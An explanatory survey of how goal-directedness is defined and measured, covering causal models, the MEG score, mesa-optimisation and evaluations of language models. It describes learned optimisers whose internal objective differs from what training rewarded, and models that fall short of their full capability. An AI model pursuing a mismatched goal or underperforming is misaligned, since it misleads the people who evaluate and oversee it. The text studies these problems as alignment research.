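The prediction test can work from a single recorded trajectory, but the consistency test requires knowing either the system's inner workings or what it would do with every possible input. That knowledge can distinguish goals that can produce the same record. On the night when two furnaces run continuously and both houses stay at 10 degrees, no prediction test can tell the thermostat set to 20 from the one set to 25. Their policies differ, because a reading of 22 would turn off only the furnace whose thermostat is set to 20.

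Consistency, however, gives no reason to prefer one interpretation to another. McGregor and colleagues call such a reason a crucial missing component, since Dennett argued that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer lies in limited cognition, but have only begun to study it. They also doubt that Orseau and colleagues' approach can separate agents from other systems, because every system is optimal for something. That objection works against sorting systems by optimality alone, but Orseau and colleagues also weigh how plausible each goal is and give contrived goals very little weight.

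The obvious next step is to combine the tests and rank the consistent interpretations by how simply they explain the behaviour. The ranking would still require choosing a language and candidate goals, as does maximum entropy goal-directedness, a later measure of how well a goal predicts actions. Someone would also have to define the system's boundary, which the free energy principle does using Markov blankets.

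Both tests leave goals partly relative to an observer. Under the prediction test, the verdict depends on the observer, and Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. More data doesn't always remove this dependence. Once the best device model and the best agent model both predict perfectly, further observations don't change the odds, so the verdict still depends on the priors. Under the consistency test, whether a machine solves a given problem is an objective fact, but it solves many problems, and the test doesn't settle which of them we should call the machine's own.

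The usefulness of the intentional stance depends on the observer's computing power as well as the choice of language. A program that searches every possible continuation of a game of Go and picks a winning move is short and contains no reference to wants. It is useless to us only because it would take far too long to run. Much of what the intentional stance saves is therefore calculation, which matters less to an observer with more computing power. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to ascribe goals to it.

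Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that even perfect physical prediction would leave something out. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker placing an order, atom by atom. Unless they also see the broker as wanting to buy shares, they will miss that a different phone call, or a written note, would have had the same effect on the market. However fast they calculate, a prediction of the broker's actual movements doesn't cover what would have happened if the broker had acted differently.

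## Can goal-directedness be measured in a causal model?

Dennett's point about the stockbroker is about what would have happened if the broker had acted differently. A *causal model* is built to answer such questions. It is a graph of variables, with arrows showing direct influence, that can be used to work out what would happen if any variable were set from outside. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal models to define an agent as a system that would choose another policy if its actions had different effects.

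A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock as a counterexample to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, which is based only on what a system actually does and so could classify a system as goal-directed when its behaviour suits a goal by chance.

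### Moving the cheese

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches its chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time.

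The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each one, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be.

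To find out whether one mechanism affects another, an experimenter changes the first, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the second responds. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows this will switch. It will also switch if, instead, the ice sends it the wrong way 75% of the time. If both change, right is the better choice again.

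The mouse needs a chance to discover the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine repeating the trial many times. Moving the cheese in every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from it, but the mouse has no chance to adapt if the cheese is moved in a single trial after the mouse has settled on a policy.

Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse is made to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The model includes nothing that the cheese affects, so no such experiment can show that the cheese is only a means to something else. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, its policy stops responding to the cheese too, which confirms that the policy had adapted because of what the choice could achieve.

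Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, these experiments correctly identify every decision and utility. One assumption is that agents always respond optimally to the changes, which few real mice would do. Another is that no two agents have the same utility. If a person and a robot helper have exactly the same goal, the procedure treats them as one agent.

### What adapts when the heater starts to cool?

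Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, making the room even colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. They count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

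Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. Most trained policies would change only if someone retrained them in a different environment. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but a policy that no longer learns generally doesn't. They admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

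The conclusion about thermostats does not apply to every heating controller. The unit modelled on Ashby's homeostat recovers from reversed wires without help from a designer, because it draws new gains until one works. If we define its policy as the current gain, the unit adapts and looks like a crude agent, but if we define it as the whole rule, including the instruction to draw again, the policy never changes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that the same system can count as adaptive or fixed, depending on the frame of reference the observer chooses.

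A commenter on *Discovering agents*, the post that announced the paper, raised a similar problem. The definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables, but physical systems don't come divided this way. The commenter asked, for instance, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors agreed that the method relies on the division, and replied that repeating a situation many times provides a natural way to make it. On this view, the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, while humans are "proper agents" because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

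Repetition clearly separates policies from choices when policies change slowly and choices change from trial to trial, as with the mouse. Another reader pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event, which makes the separation less clear.

The results also depend on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the thing the mouse wants. Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts rewards and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one.

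### Scoring a mouse by its choices

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no answer with a score and don't use mechanism variables. They point out that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, yet the earlier procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), follows Dennett in treating a policy as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions by supposing that it optimises that function.

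To make such predictions, we need to know how an imperfect optimiser would act. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d|s) = e^(β × EU(d,s)) / sum over all options d' of e^(β × EU(d',s))

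Here d is an action, s is the situation and EU is expected utility. The number β measures how rational the policy is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Negative values favour worse actions. With n options, the score is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln π_β(d|s) - ln(1/n)]

The average is over the situations the system meets and the actions it actually takes. The score measures how much better the best of these policies predicts those actions than a uniform guess would. For a series of decisions, the score is the sum of the terms for each decision. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*, which is 1.44 bits.

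In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and there is no ice. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of -1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8:

1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which makes moving towards the cheese four times as likely as moving away.
2. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = -0.50.
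3. A uniform guess gives each action a log probability of ln 0.5 = -0.69.
4. The score is -0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19 nats.

If a mouse always gets the cheese, we can predict its moves with certainty, so it scores 0 - (-0.69) = 0.69 nats. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A thermostat can also get a perfect score. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and the thermostat can heat or cool it back to 20 degrees. If it always chooses correctly, it scores 0.69 nats per decision, although Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent. MEG measures how well the goal predicts what the thermostat does in its usual surroundings, not whether it would adapt if someone reversed the wires.

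### Why Garrabrant's measure gives the same number

A score of 0.19 nats is 0.28 bits, the same score Garrabrant's measure gives a coin weighted to land heads 80% of the time. This match is not coincidental, and neither is the one between the perfect mouse and the coin that always lands heads, which both score 1 bit.

Garrabrant's measure is the smallest disturbance to the default that would do at least as well. If the default is a mouse that moves at random, it is equally likely to get the cheese or miss it. The divergence of a new distribution q from this default is 1 - H(q) bits, where H is the entropy, so the smallest disturbance is the one with the most entropy. MEG also uses the most random policy with a given level of success. Both measures therefore compare an 80-20 split with a 50-50 split.

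The match fails for the reversed formula printed in *Optimisation Measures*. It also requires a single decision that settles the outcome, so that the probabilities of the outcomes are the probabilities of the choices. Suppose we put ice on the floor, and a mouse that always chooses the correct direction slips the wrong way one time in five. It gets the cheese 80% of the time, so Garrabrant's measure, which scores results, still gives 0.28 bits. MEG scores choices, and gives 1 bit because every choice was correct. In longer tasks, results usually depend on chance as well as on choices.

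### Scale, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying every utility by the same non-zero number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the MEG score unchanged. The definition searches over β so that multiplying the utilities has no effect. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability of the perfect mouse's actions from -0.13 to -0.018, and the mouse would look more goal-directed although its preferences were the same. When the utilities double, the search halves β, which keeps the score the same.

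MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is never negative and never more than the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. For ten choices between two options, the maximum is 6.9 nats. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, so a longer task can produce a higher score. A thermostat's score for a winter is therefore higher than its score for a day, even if the thermostat works equally well throughout.

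When the utility function is known, the only feature of the policy that affects the score in these examples is how well it does. A mouse that always finds cheese on the left but finds it only 60% of the time on the right also succeeds in 80% of trials, so it gets the same score of 0.19 nats. The score doesn't reflect the fact that all its mistakes happen when the cheese is on the right.

Under this measure, a system also has no goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect. If no decision influences the utility, all policies do equally well, and the most random one chooses uniformly. Its predictions are no better than a uniform guess, so the score is 0. A thermostat that controls only indoor heating scores 0 for the goal of fine weather outside, no matter how often the weather is fine.

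The last result concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call *pseudo-terminal goals*. If a heater affects the occupants' comfort only through the room's temperature, the theorem implies that the heater must score at least as high for temperature as for comfort. Suppose the occupants are comfortable 90% of the time at 20 degrees and 30% of the time at 15. Giving those temperatures utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 ranks the heater's policies exactly as giving comfort a utility of 1 does, so a utility function over temperature can predict the heater's behaviour at least as well as one over comfort.

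One benefit is that an observer doesn't have to wait for a distant goal to be reached. If a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. The drawback is that an observer can't use MEG to tell whether temperature is an end or a means. Kenton and colleagues' experiments can distinguish the two by breaking the link between temperature and comfort, at least for a system that adapts.

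### Testing the score beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares in between are a cliff. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would have taken it.

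They calculated two scores for each policy. For the first, they used the actual reward as the utility function. For the second, they treated the utility function as unknown and trained a small neural network to find the one that best predicts the policy.

| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score with utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
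| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random actions | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the actions become more random, as they should. The score for the actual reward falls surprisingly fast, probably because even a few random steps beside a cliff greatly reduce the reward. With 10% random actions, the policy is still quite predictable, but another utility function predicts it about ten times as well as the actual reward does.

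Adding goal squares makes the task easier, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, though their figures rise slightly between three squares and four.

When the utility function is unknown, the score stays between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that values only those squares predicts it better than the actual reward does. The measure therefore picks out a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for.

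In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the score for the actual reward. It should be at least as high, because the network could in principle represent that reward. The search therefore did not find the best utility function. In general, the method gives only a lower bound on the true score.

### Where the score can mislead

The score depends heavily on the variables an observer chooses. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer restrict utility to other variables, such as the mouse's position. But an observer who leaves out the variable a system really pursues may get a much too low score. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and warn that a system may be goal-directed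 even without such evidence.

The worst possible policy can score as high as the best. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and a thermostat wired backwards scores the same as one that works. This makes some sense, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the room will be warm. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random.

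*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure that, unlike MEG, separates ability from effort. It compares a system's performance with what the system could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0, and anything worse than random scores below 0. A system that measures blocks inaccurately may therefore fail to build the tallest tower and still score 1, if it does the best it can.

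Calculating MEG also requires trying out other policies in the environment. A thermostat's log for last winter isn't enough, because it doesn't show what the temperature would have been if the heating had behaved differently. An engineer could find this out by simulating the house, but most environments are harder to simulate.

Finally, the score applies only to the situations the system meets. Suppose the cheese is always on the right. A mouse that turns right out of habit scores 0.69 nats, the same as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is then equally likely to be on either side, the first mouse's score drops to 0 and the second's stays at 0.69. Kenton and colleagues' method is stronger here because it involves deliberately moving the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under such interventions might fix the problem, but leave this to future work.

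Interventions can't always identify a system's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments on behaviour can do so in principle if the observer can see everything and design new environments, and if the system maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. It considers these conditions unlikely to hold for language model agents.

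### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured in a causal model. It tests MEG on variations of the mouse-and-cheese example.

In one case, there is no cheese, so every policy does equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard object that random wandering then becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and that any agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. The no-influence result answers the second objection, because the score is 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available here, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed". This is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than a uniform guess, whatever scores other policies could get.

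The first complaint is more serious. A hungry mouse might search every corner of an empty maze, and its MEG score for cheese would still be 0. This is the old problem of missing goals, and it has the same solution. We need to find out what the mouse would do if there were cheese, which a score from the empty maze can't show.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the mouse with a stone. They accept that the no-influence result may deal with this case. It does if the stone has only one option, because the highest possible score is then ln 1 = 0. But a modeller might include three options, because someone could push the stone towards the cheese, push it away, or leave it where it is. The stone always stays put and never gets the cheese, while a random policy would get it a third of the time. The best prediction therefore comes from a policy that avoids cheese, which stays put with probability 1/2,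 compared with 1/3 for the random policy. The stone scores ln(1/2) - ln(1/3) = 0.41 nats, as if it were avoiding cheese. For the goal of staying where it is, it scores the maximum of 1.10 nats.

The no-influence result doesn't rule out the stone as goal-directed, because pushing the stone would make a difference. Kenton and colleagues' definition does, since the stone would behave the same way wherever the cheese was. The stone is therefore a good reason not to treat a high MEG score as sufficient for having a goal.

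In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the no-influence result applies, because the mouse's choices lead to different states on the way, even though these have the same utility. As stated, the result covers only utilities that the decisions can't influence in the graph. But its proof requires only that all policies achieve the same expected utility, which is true here, so the score is 0 however one draws the graph.

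The last case has two mice that smell the cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the graph contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other also has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

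Part of this difficulty comes from how the example is set up. If each mouse could see only the other's previous move, there would be no loop. The observer can also score one mouse at a time by holding the other's policy fixed. The second mouse still reacts to the first, so a successful bluff counts in the first mouse's favour. But if the second mouse learns to see through bluffs, the environment changes during the measurement, and the no-influence result doesn't cover this case. Such a change makes the measurement difficult, perhaps impossible in practice, but not subjective.

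The better argument for their conclusion is that behaviour doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or anything that relieves hunger. If the maze only ever contains cheddar, all these goals predict the same movements and get the same score. An experimenter could add mozzarella to test whether the mouse wants cheddar or any cheese, but there would always be further distinctions to test. No theorem about MEG removes this problem, because the observer has to list the possible goals before calculating anything.

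Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone uses to study it. This seems right, but it is weaker than their title suggests. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, anyone who uses the same maze, options and utility function will get a score of 0.19 nats for the mouse, though they could still disagree about whether cheese was the right goal to test for.

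## What have tests for goals in neural networks found?

Two heating controllers can run a furnace identically for years and still work differently. One follows a table that lists a heater output for each outdoor temperature, such as 2 degrees per hour when it is 0 outside and 3 when it is minus 10. The other is a planner that measures how fast the house loses heat, simulates several outputs and picks the one that leads to 20 degrees. While the heat-loss rate k stays at 0.1 per hour, both controllers keep the house at 20. If draughts raise k to 0.12 when it is 0 outside, the planner holds 20 by raising the output to 2.4 degrees per hour, while the table keeps it at 2 and the house cools to 16.7.

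Both controllers would get the same score on MEG, the measure MacDermott and colleagues proposed, until the draughts appear. An engineer could extend the table to cover draughts, and then only some other change would distinguish the two. Inspecting the controllers' internals would be quicker.

Looking inside a neural network is much harder. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the network gets good results. Nobody writes rules that researchers could read to see whether the network is a table or a planner. Researchers have therefore tried to infer goals from networks' internal activity, or to design behavioural tests that reveal more than success or failure.

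### Internal search, selection and control

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The planner is an optimiser by this definition, but the table isn't because it doesn't search, even if whoever calculated it did a lot of searching. Training is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that itself searches in this way, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective a *mesa-objective*.

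The mesa-objective can differ from what the training rewarded. In one example, a program is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in those mazes doesn't show which. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might skilfully head for a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, the objective a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. Every system has a behavioural objective, if only a trivial one like Shah's utility function. For example, a bottle cap's behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search makes coherent goals likely, but admit that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

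The alignment researcher Abram Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs one, and only that final choice matters. In *control*, a system such as a heat-seeking missile gets a single path through the world, and every step matters.

The distinction between selection and control helps explain why a thermostat's optimisation was so hard to measure in bits. A selection process has an explicit set of options, so an observer can compare its output with a random pick from that set. A controller such as a thermostat produces only one course of events, so the observer has to decide what would have happened otherwise.

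Thermostats, plants and missiles that steer by formula are not optimisers under the 2019 definition. Demski thinks the definition leaves out some powerful systems, which could cause serious harm by steering towards the wrong target, though not by secretly planning to. A chess program also steers, but it does so by searching through possible moves, so it counts as an optimiser under the definition.

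Some systems are hard to classify as selection or control. The heating unit modelled on Ashby's homeostat tries random gains and keeps one that works, which looks like selection. But the house gets too cold or too hot during each bad trial, so every trial has consequences, as in control. Demski is unsure whether the distinction separates kinds of system or only ways of analysing them.

A commenter on Demski's essay suggested that any system that searches internally also steers the world. Another replied that a search relies on the system's model of the world, and if that model is wrong, the plans the search finds may achieve nothing. Finding a search inside a network would therefore not prove that the network steers anything. It is also possible for a network to steer well without containing a search.

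### Can a classifier recognise sparse rewards?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a sign of goals that is easier to detect than search. They treat a policy as goal-directed if it does nearly as well as possible for many *sparse* reward functions, which give or take away points in only a few situations. They reason that sparse rewards favour policies that work towards a distant payoff.

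To get a score, they generate some policies by optimising for random sparse rewards and an equal number by optimising for random dense ones. They then train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to tell which group a policy came from. If it gives a probability p that the policy came from the sparse group, then

goal-directedness = p / (1 - p)

A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4, and a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 1. Some experiments use random policies as the comparison group instead.

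In toy worlds with ten states, classifiers could tell optimised policies from random ones, mainly by whether the policy stayed in the same state. They were not good enough to separate policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for dense rewards. In a game where a taxi collects passengers, classifiers did separate the two, but failed a later check. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the actions in each of a set of policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings stayed almost the same. The classifiers were probably measuring something closer to how often the taxi stood still.

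The language model experiments used Meta's Llama-2-7B. Language models learn to predict each *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Xu and Rivera trained the dense version on its errors across all the tokens in a set of maths problems, and the sparse version on its errors for only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. The classifier's input was the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on models trained on a different set of maths problems.

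The classifier's accuracy was above 70% for the dense version. It rated one-token models as the most sparse, then ten-token models, then dense ones. It also applied the label "sparse" about 66% of the time to a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a common method that gives one training signal per text.

These results show that training leaves detectable traces, but sparsity is not the same as goal-directedness. In the language model experiments, it isn't clear that sparse training encourages a distant goal. The expected error on a randomly chosen token equals the average error over all tokens, so both versions train the model to do the same thing, and the sparse version only gives it less information per text. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up side effects of the training process, and that there is no accepted standard to check it against.

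Even a perfect classifier would not settle which definition of goal-directedness is right. Suppose one heating controller is trained with points for every minute the house is near 20 degrees, and another with points awarded only once, at dawn. A classifier might tell them apart, but Hubinger and colleagues would still ask whether either controller searches, and Kenton and colleagues would ask whether either would adapt if its heater started cooling the house.

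Rajcic and Søgaard raise a broader objection, that different networks can implement the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is too weak to support Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that networks don't encode goals directly. They acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault, and a network that only sorts points into groups is a poor example of something with a goal. Raw weights may also be harder to interpret than the activations that Xu and Rivera used.

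### Does a model do as well as it can?

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't fully try. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates the two with the formula

GD = (R - R_random) / (R_capable - R_random)

R is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_capable is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

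Estimating R_capable is the hard part. In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The model can measure as often as it likes, and averaging nine measurements cuts the typical error to a third. To find out how well a model can measure, the team first asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors as large as the model's to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

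Two blocks chosen at random from four have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest have a total height of 17. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to average 16.8 but averages only 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67. A second model measures less well and could average only 16.2, so it scores 1 if it reaches that average. MEG depends on success instead, so it would give the two models roughly the same score.

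There were three other tasks:

- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Do the same, but also build the towers one move at a time. Each move has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a 20% chance of coming with a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- Do all of this without being given the heights.

The team tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. All are now old. The team had also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's responses.

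Most models fell short of a score of 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Several models reached 1 when they only had to divide blocks of known height. The main weakness was gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

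Models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. The ranking also roughly matched how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that short subtasks bring out a model's full ability. It also counts only effort towards the goal in the instructions. Training may have taught a model to keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early might be consistently pursuing brevity. Orseau and colleagues' definition lets the observer look for the goal that best explains the behaviour, so such a model could count as strongly goal-directed under it. A simple on-off thermostat, meanwhile, scores 1 under the method if it makes full use of its one ability, even though it does no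 planning.

### Consistent errors and random ones

If a model fails, its errors might all point the same way, as they would if it were pursuing another goal, or they might scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose a heater is meant to keep a house at 20 degrees, but the house is at 17 on half the nights and 21 on the other half. The average is 19, so bias² is 1. The variance is 4 and the total error is 5, so the error-incoherence is 0.8. A heater that always leaves the house at 18 has an error-incoherence of 0.

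Hägele and colleagues usually asked a model each question at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on divergence instead of squared distance.

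The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of this. But even on the same question, longer-than-average attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

Larger models were not always more coherent. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, a larger model can vary less and still be more incoherent. For example, if bias² falls from 4 to 0.25 and variance from 4 to 1, total error drops from 8 to 1.25, but variance's share of it rises from 50% to 80%.

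In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They describe this as a simple version of training a mesa-optimiser. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

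They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion is less certain than the measurements, because a model can have bias without pursuing a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may just have learned a false fact. The error of the proportional heater that settles at 18 degrees is also all bias, although the heater corrects towards 20.

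Variance also doesn't show that a system has no goal. Suppose a controller minimises the electricity bill by heating a house only when power is cheap. The house might be 17 degrees one night and 23 the next, averaging 20. An observer who assumed the target was 20 degrees would classify all of the controller's error as variance, even though it may be achieving the lowest possible bill.

The tasks also gave wrong goals little chance to appear. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted. When an objective doesn't match, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink.

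They also argue that optimisers are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems, so we shouldn't expect networks to become optimisers without considerable effort. Whether optimisers are rare depends on the definition. Their rarity is plausible if an optimiser must pursue one exact objective. But under Flint's definition even an unheated house counts as an optimiser, and a heated house stays within the same narrow temperature band when the heater's gain changes slightly.

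### Wrong moves on a mistaken map

A model can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests for this by comparing a model's moves with both its actual surroundings and what it seems to believe about them. The model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. It received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

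The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and got through. But when the team removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The team suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

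To find out how the model represented the grid, the team trained *probes*, small networks that predict what is in each square from the model's activations. The better type of probe predicted correctly about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but was often wrong about walls.

The team then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps, and about 82% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the decoded map. The team concludes that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

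That is a reasonable interpretation, but the 58% needs a comparison with chance. The model has only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some wrong moves would fit a mistaken map by accident. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, so the probes probably missed information that the model was using. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the decoded map's match above the real grid's, but also made matching easier.

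Other probes tested for plans. A probe predicted the model's first move correctly 42% of the time from activations recorded just before the model began to reason, and 66% of the time from those recorded afterwards. For longer sequences, accuracy fell after reasoning. Before reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves all correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to shift the information that probes can decode away from the overall layout and towards the next step.

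This is modest evidence for a goal by the standard of Biehl and Virgo, whose test is whether a system's actions suit its beliefs. It is weaker evidence for a search, because a network that had memorised good routes and compared no alternatives could also have activations that predict its next few moves.

### Changing a stored goal

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The team therefore replaced some of GPT-OSS-20B's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the text positions the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the team replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer.

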